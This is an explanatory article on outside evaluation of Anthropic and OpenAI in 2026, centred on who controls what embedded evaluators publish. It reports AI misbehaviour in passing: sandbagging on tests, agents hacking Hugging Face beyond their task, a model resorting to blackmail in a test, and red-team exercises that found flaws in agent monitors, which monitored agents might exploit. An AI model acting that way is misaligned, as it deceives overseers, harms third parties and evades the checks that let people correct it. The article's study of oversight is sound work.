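# Independent audits of Anthropic and OpenAI, and who controls what the auditors publish

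## How outsiders test AI models, and what the two companies promised

In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for the company that built an AI model test the model or the safety practices around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run their own safety tests and publish summaries of the results. Outside evaluators check that work and look for what it missed. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because a failure in one could do the most harm and because the companies that train them know far more about them than anyone else.

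In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies, much as employees do, and to respect their independence as authors. The dispute over those promises followed in October and November, as the terms of the actual agreements became public. It is about whether the company that owns the information or the evaluator who has seen it decides what the public learns, or whether an outside rule binds them both.

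### From the contract to the published report

The company and the evaluator first agree on which model or practice to examine, what question to answer, how long the work will take and which materials the evaluator may use. The question can be narrow, such as whether a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, addressed the much broader question of how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. The same agreement usually sets the confidentiality terms, so the two sides may settle any dispute over publication before testing starts.

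The lowest level of access is the interface that any paying customer uses. An evaluator learns more from a version of the model without its safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, reveal still more because they can show when a behaviour first appeared. Access can also extend to internal documents, logs and staff. Under scoped access, the evaluator gets only the materials that the two sides agreed on for a particular assessment. Under employee-level access, the evaluator has access to systems, documents and colleagues similar to that of the company's own staff. Some facts are hard to check under either arrangement, such as whether the model being tested is the one that customers will get. The company may formally confirm such a fact in an attestation, which the evaluator may then publish.

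Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks and scoring the results, or by putting it in a situation where it could gain by misbehaving and watching what it does. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and 192 language models. The method detected naive sandbagging, but this is weaker evidence that it would catch a model that hides its ability skilfully. The paper also found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace several of the full benchmarks, reducing the testing needed by 97 to 99 percent, which matters to an evaluator with only a few days of access. To assess a company's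 practices, evaluators read documents, question staff and compare the answers with the records.

The evaluator then drafts a report and sends it to the company, which ordinarily corrects factual errors and asks for redactions, the removal of specific information before publication. Editorial control is the broader power to change, approve or block the report itself. The boundary is not always clear in practice, because a company with a wide enough right to redact can remove the substance of a report it has no right to block.

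METR's October assessment shows one way to settle this problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. This is a disclosure of limits, meaning a right to say publicly what an evaluator could not see, test or print. Apollo Research, another evaluator, calls it "meta-transparency".

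OpenAI's account of external testing describes two ways the work can be published. The company may summarise it in its own words in a system card, the document it issues about a model at release. Or the assessors, as OpenAI calls the evaluators, may publish a more detailed report of their own "following confidentiality and accuracy review".

### Audits, release tests and embedded evaluation

An audit is an outside check against stated criteria, and it ends in a formal conclusion. A financial auditor compares a firm's accounts with published accounting standards and signs an opinion on whether they comply. Much AI testing has no equivalent of the standards or the signed opinion. Instead, the evaluator reports what the model did, under which conditions, and how worrying that seems.

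Everyday usage blurs the distinction. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to reports that the company had restricted "independent auditing" of failures by its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use "audits" for statistical checks on a single model. The European Union's AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures, Fortune (2026) reported in January. The Act's accompanying code of practice asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access for testing, but a developer can meet that request without anyone issuing an audit opinion.

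The timing of a test matters as much as its form. In a release test, outsiders examine a finished or nearly finished model shortly before the public gets it. The Trump administration has a voluntary version for some advanced models, which could give officials access for up to 30 days, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process". Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability, a level at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. A test in the last month comes too late to provide safeguards during development, and by then the company may have been using the model internally for some time.

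Embedded evaluation is an attempt to close that gap by having outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. The idea is prominent now because of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive says he wants evaluators to examine training pipelines and processes as well as completed models. Amodei wants them to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, which is whether an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. Verifying commitments is close to an audit, with the company's own promises as the criteria, but assessing alignment is not, because researchers have no agreed standard to measure against.

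Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Evaluators in a voluntary programme resemble these supervisors more in their daily work than in their authority. A bank supervisor has legal powers and answers to a public body, while an evaluator has only what the company has agreed to give, and the company can decline to renew the arrangement. Amodei has since called for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a law and lists "testing and auditing" separately from "embedded evaluators", which suggests that Anthropic does not regard one as a substitute for the other.

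*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes Anthropic's first arrangement for embedding outside researchers. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. These conversations may be more useful than the laptops, since searching documents helps only someone who already knows what to look for.

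### Who the evaluators are

The field is small, and its members differ in what they test and in how they earn their living.

- METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews companies' assessments of risk.
- Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for examining how AI models behave and why.
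- Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies how to prevent damage from AI systems that may be working against their developers.
- Goodfire, a company in San Francisco, works on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause a pandemic or build a biological weapon.
- Faculty, a British AI company that belongs to the consultancy Accenture, tests models as a commercial service.
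- The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for the British government.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, does similar work for the American government.

Several outside groups work with one or both companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's first group of embedded assessors includes Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Because METR has staff examining both companies, it has a rare basis for comparing them, but it must also keep a great deal of their confidential information separate.

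Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong. It also says they should be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

### The September promises

Both companies made their promises at the end of a bad summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. METR later investigated the incident. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Senator Blumenthal sent his letter the same week.

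Amodei answered on Saturday, 12 September, with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind: AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. The plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination among governments worldwide. The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down means little if outsiders can't check it. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once, whatever its competitors did, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

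Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that this was the same access that Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have, and that the evaluators would have the right to publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, described this right in nearly the same words and quoted what it would cover: "key findings about risk levels, incidents, practices", together with the access that evaluators had or had not received.

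That list lets evaluators tell the public what access they were denied, so a company could not restrict access and then take credit for a clean report. But an evaluator might be free to publish the conclusion that a risk is low and still have no right to publish the measurements behind it. This distinction mattered in practice within two months. In November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

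Altman replied on the day the essay was published. In the message, which Reece (2026) reproduced in *Pacing the frontier*, he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", added "we will do the same", and promised more detail soon. Altman committed to access but did not mention publication, so "the same" could include Amodei's terms on editorial control or mean access alone. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both companies, also expressed support within hours, according to Ough.

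In a document on 22 September, OpenAI pledged "editorial independence" for its outside assessors. This protects their judgement but does not by itself settle which facts they may publish. Newspapers with editorial independence still take legal advice before publishing. An assessor's conclusions will survive intact if OpenAI limits its review to trade secrets and plain errors, but may not if it stretches "accuracy" to cover interpretations it dislikes.

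Both companies made exceptions for confidential information. OpenAI's account of external testing includes a confidentiality check before publication. Anthropic explained its exceptions on 15 October, saying that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training or of the computing power it uses. It also said that it could not veto METR's reports and could demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Сизов lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR described a considerably broader right to redact, which covered any non-public information in its October assessment.

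Ough recalled that OpenAI had announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year, but thought Amodei's plan might last longer because visible self-regulation could keep legislators away. By 18 September, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) was reporting on a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the embedding.

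The later criticism of OpenAI depends partly on which promise critics hold it to. At the end of September, AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to use outside auditors or evaluators. When OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible and welcomed the choice of assessors. But he noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, which he thought the agreements did not meet. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers shared this view.

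### Events to December 2026

- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible for hacking Hugging Face.
- 26 August: METR publishes its investigation of the incident.
- 9 September: Senator Blumenthal writes to Altman about the agents and about reported limits on independent auditing.
- 12 September: Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman says that OpenAI will do the same.
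- 18 September: The press reports the letter that Hinton backed.
- 22 September: OpenAI publishes its document on "editorial independence".
- 29 September: AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, join the White House Accord.
- 13 October: Reuters reports that both companies had sought tight control over what evaluators publish.
- 14 October: METR sets out its approach to risk assessment, including its policy on transparency.
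- 15 October: Anthropic announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access.
- 5 November: METR publishes its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, with redactions.
- 16 November: OpenAI announces agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments.
- 18 November: NPR reports researchers' complaints that OpenAI's programme falls far short of its promise.
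- 30 November: Amodei proposes legislation that would include both auditing and embedded evaluators.
- 1 December: Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the proposal a step in the right direction but argues for a pause and an international agreement.

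## The companies' case for controlling what evaluators publish

The talks over how to carry out the September promises stayed private until 13 October, when Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. A lot of money was at stake, since AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings, according to Reuters.

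### What Reuters reported, and on whose word

The Reuters story relies on three unnamed people. Two knew about the negotiations, and the third knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators. Reuters attributed each claim separately. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), an account of the story on the technology site The Next Web, gives the attribution for the two October dates.

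| Claim | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| Both companies sought significant control over publication, for fear of exposing trade secrets | Two people familiar with the talks |
| Both feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals | The same two people |
| Both wanted strict control until at least 5 October | The same two people |
| Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved forward by 8 October | One of the two |
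| Measures under discussion would have company employees observe embedded teams and stop evaluators from working at two companies at once | One of the two |
| What a company treats as secret can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions | A third person, who knew of past dealings |

Two sources are a fair basis for the central claim, and the companies' replies to Reuters did not flatly contradict it. The claim of movement by 8 October is less well supported, because it rests on one person's impression and concerns only Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement a week later that a METR team had started work makes it more plausible.

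The story is about what the companies asked for, which may differ from what they got. The timing is still awkward for them, since 5 October was 23 days after Amodei promised publication without editorial control and 13 days after OpenAI's document on editorial independence.

The two measures under discussion address a concern separate from publication, which is that evaluators remember what a company redacts from their reports. A company may therefore want to monitor embedded teams or keep them away from competitors. But employees may be less candid with an evaluator while a colleague takes notes, and a ban on working at two companies could shrink an already small field, depending on whether it applied to individuals or to whole organisations. METR now has agreements with both companies, so the talks evidently did not lead to a ban on whole organisations.

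Reuters also saw a contract, and the secondary accounts of it contradict each other. According to Stan, it stated that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports the opposite, that the contracts prevent evaluators from disclosing confidential information unless the company authorises it. Radar Digital's version fits better with everything else that is known. OpenAI says it removes confidential details, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's October assessment, and companies whose contracts already let evaluators publish secrets freely would have had little left to negotiate. The clause may also have let evaluators publish conclusions based on confidential material but not the material itself, which could explain both accounts.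 Because both are paraphrases, neither is a reliable basis for an argument until someone quotes the clause.

### The two replies

Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

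Companies have a sensible reason to treat newcomers differently. Testing a frontier model is difficult, and a new evaluator may mistake a quirk of the test for a dangerous ability, or miss an ability by prompting the model badly. A false alarm from inside Anthropic would embarrass both the evaluator and the company. But Anthropic could catch most such errors by commenting on a draft. A right of approval also lets the company stop a report that the evaluator still believes after hearing its comments.

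Requiring new evaluators to get Anthropic's permission before they publish gives the company editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise if the requirement applies to evaluators who work inside the company. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, might count as a new evaluator. Unless the contract sets an end date for the learning period, Anthropic decides when an evaluator has learned enough to publish without its permission.

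OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say so when it has made large cuts. It appears to claim less control than Anthropic, because it would have no say over an evaluator's conclusions. How much less in practice depends on what counts as "confidential" and what counts as a "large" cut. Deleting one number can change a reader's view of a risk more than deleting three pages, and an evaluator who may disclose only large cuts could not mention the missing number.

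Neither reply rules out what the two people described. Anthropic said the account did not cover all its evaluators, and OpenAI denied one form of control but defended another.

### What rivals could learn

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. The law protects it against theft, but that protection generally ends once the information is public. This gives the companies a good argument for reviewing reports before publication, because an evaluator can later publish a passage the company should not have redacted, but nobody can make a published secret confidential again. The argument is weaker when a report describes a danger that exists now, since a finding published a year late may be no use to anyone.

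Embedded evaluators could disclose more than outside testers because they see more of the company's work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch models take shape in training and follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys them. Someone who spends three months among the people training a model may learn how to make one, while an outsider who tests the finished model learns only what it does.

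Competitors want to learn about the companies' models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information about Chinese competitors' attempts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The exchanges focused on Claude's reasoning, coding and ability to act as an agent.

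These figures are good evidence that competitors have a motive to copy Anthropic's models, but much weaker evidence that evaluators' reports are a serious leak, because the copying went through Anthropic's own product. A developer that can question Claude 16 million times has less need of a redacted safety report. It can't learn from the product how Anthropic prepares its training data, how it divides its computing power, or which experiments failed. A report that included those details would help a competitor a lot, but most safety findings do not require them.

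People outside the companies also recognise the commercial pressure. Tech Brew (2025), covering a report on AI transparency by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted an interviewee who saw "a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy" and thought that competitors would exploit even a small concession. The interviewee was explaining why companies let their public documentation go out of date, and suggested regulation and industry-wide standards as a remedy. If every company had to disclose the same things, none would be at a disadvantage for doing so. The competitive argument is therefore strongest against a company disclosing alone. Anthropic put itself in that position when it promised to embed evaluators whatever its competitors did.

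The law also limits secrecy. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, a Californian law on disclosing training data, arguing that it amounted to an outright seizure of trade secrets. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, called this the most aggressive of xAI's claims. Its author knew of nobody who had ever won such an argument over trade secrets, and saw good reasons to think xAI would not be the first. A law can make Anthropic and OpenAI disclose some of their secrets even though they own them. For now, their power over evaluators' reports comes from the contracts they negotiate.

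### What attackers could learn

The security argument for controlling publication does not depend on anyone's profits. In March 2026 METR published an account of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it published a similar account of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, according to METR's summaries (2026).

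A full description of a flaw in a monitor helps engineers repair it, but it also helps anyone who wants to get past the monitor, possibly including the AI agents being monitored, since they can read published reports too. Tests of biological knowledge raise the same problem, because an evaluator who finds that a model gives useful instructions for making a virus cannot publish those instructions as proof.

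The long-established practice in software security is for researchers to report a flaw privately to the manufacturer, wait for the repair and then publish the details. This supports delaying the publication of details, and perhaps permanently omitting them in biology, but it does not require the company to approve the report. An evaluator can say immediately that it found serious flaws and add the details when they are safe to publish.

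The companies must also consider whether evaluators can protect what they learn from theft. METR disclosed on 31 August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, but it only gave access to models that were already public. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing infrastructure. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case.

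Attackers evidently consider METR worth targeting, and it will become a more attractive target as its staff learn more about both companies. A nonprofit is unlikely to match the security of a company with Anthropic's budget. But a veto over published reports does not stop thieves from taking files and credentials. Having evaluators work on company machines in company offices, which keeps confidential material off their own systems, protects Anthropic against theft better than any right to edit their reports. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by giving METR's team company laptops.

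### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

On 8 October, five days before the Reuters story, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers it had accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers denied the accusation and warned of a chilling effect.

If OpenAI is right, the case shows that working with evaluators creates new ways for information to leave a company. But it is weak support for letting companies control what evaluators publish, because the alleged leak went from employees to an evaluator, and a right to edit METR's reports would not have prevented it. A clear rule about what staff may tell evaluators would be a better remedy.

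If the researchers are right, people who talk to evaluators can lose their jobs over information they never passed on. Other employees would then tell evaluators less. That would badly damage embedded evaluation, which relies on candid conversation. Evaluators might have little to report even if they were completely free to publish.

Computer Weekly reported on a 2024 open letter signed by AI company employees and the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories accepted that employees should first raise concerns about risk through a confidential process, once an adequate one existed, that reached the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Until then, they said, current and former employees should remain free to report their concerns to the public. An embedded evaluator could be the independent organisation in such a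 process, but only if employees know in advance that they may speak to it. Anthropic made this clear to its staff by encouraging them to talk to METR's team.

### Whether less protection would mean less access

The companies could also argue that evaluators who insist on publishing freely will end up seeing less. Anthropic and OpenAI give employee-level access voluntarily, and a company that can't control what happens to its secrets can easily protect them by not showing them to evaluators. The public might then get unredacted reports, but only because the evaluators hadn't seen any confidential information.

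Recent events show that access can stop at short notice. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. A month later the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK AI Security Institute would keep its access to frontier models before release. This followed a White House hold, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Even a government body therefore depends on others' decisions. But the episode can't show that Anthropic would have given more access in exchange for tighter control over publication, because publication was not in dispute.

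After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had resorted to blackmail during a test, Goldman (2025) warned in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that a backlash against such openness could make other companies less forthcoming. A company that publishes an alarming result gets worse press than one that never ran the test. Control over evaluators' reports would give companies some protection against that, but would also let them suppress the results that the public most needs. Goldman's own answer, to judge by the headline, was that the public should know about the misbehaviour and also understand what it means.

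Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and both published the results on their blogs. This caused no apparent harm, even though direct competitors have good reason to look for each other's secrets. However, the models were already public, so the companies had few secrets to protect. The exercise suggests that publication is easy when evaluators have limited access, which is close to what the companies would predict from their argument that openness and access compete.

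The other test, described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), is harder for the companies to explain. In this trial, AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without either side revealing its secrets. AVERI wanted to hide its questions so that Google could not prepare the model for them, and Google wanted to hide the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Both sides first approved the code that would run the test. The encrypted questions and the weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's hardware, which could prove to both sides that it was running only the approved code. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

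The method protected both parties' secrets, but no safety score for Gemini was published. AVERI gave Google a confidential report instead. This was a small pilot of the method, and a score based on so little testing might have misled people. Still, it shows that removing the risk to trade secrets does not automatically lead to publication. A company may have other reasons to keep a result private, including not wanting to publicize a bad one.

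### When the secret is also the evidence

The companies' best argument is that independent evaluators can examine what the public cannot see. Anthropic said in October that it gives evaluators deep access to information it can't publish, and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Patients rely on doctors in a similar way, without reading the lab results themselves. On this view, the public loses little when a passage is redacted, because someone competent and independent has read it.

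But the argument works only if the evaluator can state its conclusions freely. Readers who can't check the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, and they can't do that if they suspect the company approved it. So the case for withholding facts counts against letting a company approve conclusions. It supports OpenAI's stated practice better than Anthropic's treatment of new evaluators, provided that OpenAI keeps its cuts narrow.

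Keeping them narrow is difficult because, as the third person told Reuters, the information a company guards most closely is often what shows how dangerous its models are. Anthropic withholds details of its training and computing power from competitors, but readers would need those details to judge how fast its models are improving, whether AI is doing more of the work, and how much time is left to prepare safeguards.

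On the day METR published its November assessment, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as in the previous year, despite Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's power to redact did not keep this embarrassing figure out of the news. But Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that readers would want if they doubted the figure or wondered whether the pace was still rising. The company may have had good commercial reasons for every cut, but the public can't judge those reasons without seeing what was removed.

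Companies also have an incentive to mark too much as secret, because an employee will get in trouble for letting a real secret through but probably not for blacking out a harmless paragraph. A copyright lawsuit that music publishers brought against Anthropic offers some evidence of this. In a filing that opposed Anthropic's request to keep excerpts of the record sealed, Concord Music (2025) quoted the court as saying that "there clearly is an issue" of "over-designation" by Anthropic, meaning that it had marked ordinary material as secret. The court added that much of the information was "definitely not" highly confidential, and hoped that this had been a mistake. Concord was Anthropic's opponent and chose the quotations to suit its case, though the words were the court's own. Lawyers in a lawsuit may also be more cautious than a safety team reviewing a report.

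In the lawsuit, a judge could read the disputed pages and overrule Anthropic. But an evaluator who thinks a redaction goes too far can appeal only if the contract names someone to appeal to. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there are no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

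## The critics' case for publication without company approval

Most critics of the two companies accept that some facts must stay secret. They object to letting a company decide which conclusions about its own safety the public may read. They would let Anthropic or OpenAI correct errors in a draft and ask the evaluator to leave out a dangerous detail, but would not give either company the power to approve, soften or withhold the report.

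### The letter of 18 September

The fullest statement of this view is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that Hinton signed. The forum is an association of twelve research organisations, including METR and AVERI. It published the letter six days after Amodei's essay and four days before OpenAI's document on editorial independence. The signatories welcomed the companies' offers and called on every frontier company to embed evaluators, under at least five conditions:

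1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them or gives them other significant business, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
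3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The company limits its non-disclosure agreements, lets evaluators speak promptly and freely to its board, and allows them to publish both findings and evidence. It may ask for redactions only within a fixed time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
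4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people signed, all in a personal capacity. Besides Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Stuart Russell, they include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Yejin Choi of Stanford, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Several others work for evaluators that now have arrangements with one or both companies. Charles Foster is on METR's policy staff, Samira Nedungadi works at SecureBio,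 and Jacob Steinhardt runs Transluce. Their signatures do not bind their employers, but outsiders can judge what those employers later agreed to against the conditions.

The signatories want auditors to have full editorial control, with limited redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own arrangements with established evaluators in similar terms, so the companies and the signatories disagree less than the public argument suggests.

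The signatories' letter would still leave companies considerable control over what auditors publish. A time limit would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely through review. The word "critical" also sets a higher bar for redaction than Anthropic had to meet in METR's October assessment, where it could redact anything non-public. But the signatories include intellectual property among the permitted reasons for redaction, and they name nobody to decide whether a company has exaggerated its importance. A company that followed the letter in good faith could therefore remove details about training and computing power.

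The signatories' demand for free communication with the board would help with this problem, but only inside the company. Directors could read material withheld from the public, so managers could not use redactions to keep bad news from the board.

### Why critics want the evidence as well

The companies argue that the public can rely on a competent evaluator's conclusions without seeing all the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published a week after the letter, Cotra (2026) gave the best reason to doubt this. The science of how people might lose control of AI is very young, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

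Cotra considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because AI companies seldom make safety claims in a standard form that an outsider could show to be true or false. Cotra adds that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Standards in a young field come from many people comparing cases and arguing about which warning signs mattered. If only one evaluator has seen the evidence from Anthropic, other researchers can't correct the evaluator's mistakes or learn from its successes.

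Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make evaluation results useful now that companies had promised to let evaluators in. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Others can repeat a test only if they know how the first team ran it, so redacting the method does more harm than redacting a single result.

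The best reply comes from *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, eight months before the promises. It accepts that outsiders know too little about the companies' systems, but argues that public transparency alone cannot fix this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Most readers would learn nothing from even a complete set of training logs. The paper proposes giving auditors deep and secure access instead.

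That is true of most readers, but Cotra's argument needs only a few hundred researchers who could read the logs and disagree about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* also concedes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack important features that are standard in more established industries. Readers have less reason to defer to a profession that is still working out its methods. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the evidence a company could publish without real harm, which surely varies. A test of whether a model can help make a virus may produce almost nothing publishable, while a survey of how much time AI saves a company's engineers could produce a good deal.

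### The conflict of interest

A company that reviews a report about itself has a financial interest in the findings. In September, Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion in a stock-market listing, at a valuation of $2 trillion. A finding that its safeguards do not work could cost Anthropic far more than the price of any evaluation. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and laws, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

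There is strong evidence that both companies have a motive to hide unwelcome findings, and the Reuters account of the negotiations shows that both wanted the power to do so. This doesn't show that either company has used that power to hide one. METR's November assessment is some evidence that they haven't. According to NPR, it raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation in response. A company that used its redactions mainly to avoid bad publicity would have wanted to block that conclusion.

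Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but may not request the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This rule is useful but probably hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about a secret system is also confidential, and the company can always give confidentiality as its reason.

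Evaluators who could publish without company approval would still have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies the letter's demand for independence to the organisations behind it. He argues that many of them began with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing disasters from AI. Some of the donors have also invested in AI companies, and staff move among the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

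Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who signed the letter as chief executive of Guidelight, one of the forum's members. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropy in the effective altruism movement. Another signatory, Rajiv Dattani, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

Bak-Coleman applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a conflict. He thinks many outsiders would, and asks how readers would feel about evaluators with similar ties to oil, tobacco or drug companies. Olson reported similar distrust in the industry, where sceptics cited a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic and thought these would make METR unacceptable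 to Anthropic's competitors.

Nobody has shown that these connections changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says his argument is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. The counterargument is that few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned how at the companies that build them. An evaluator with no such ties might not know where to look. The signatories ask evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, which is realistic in so small a field.

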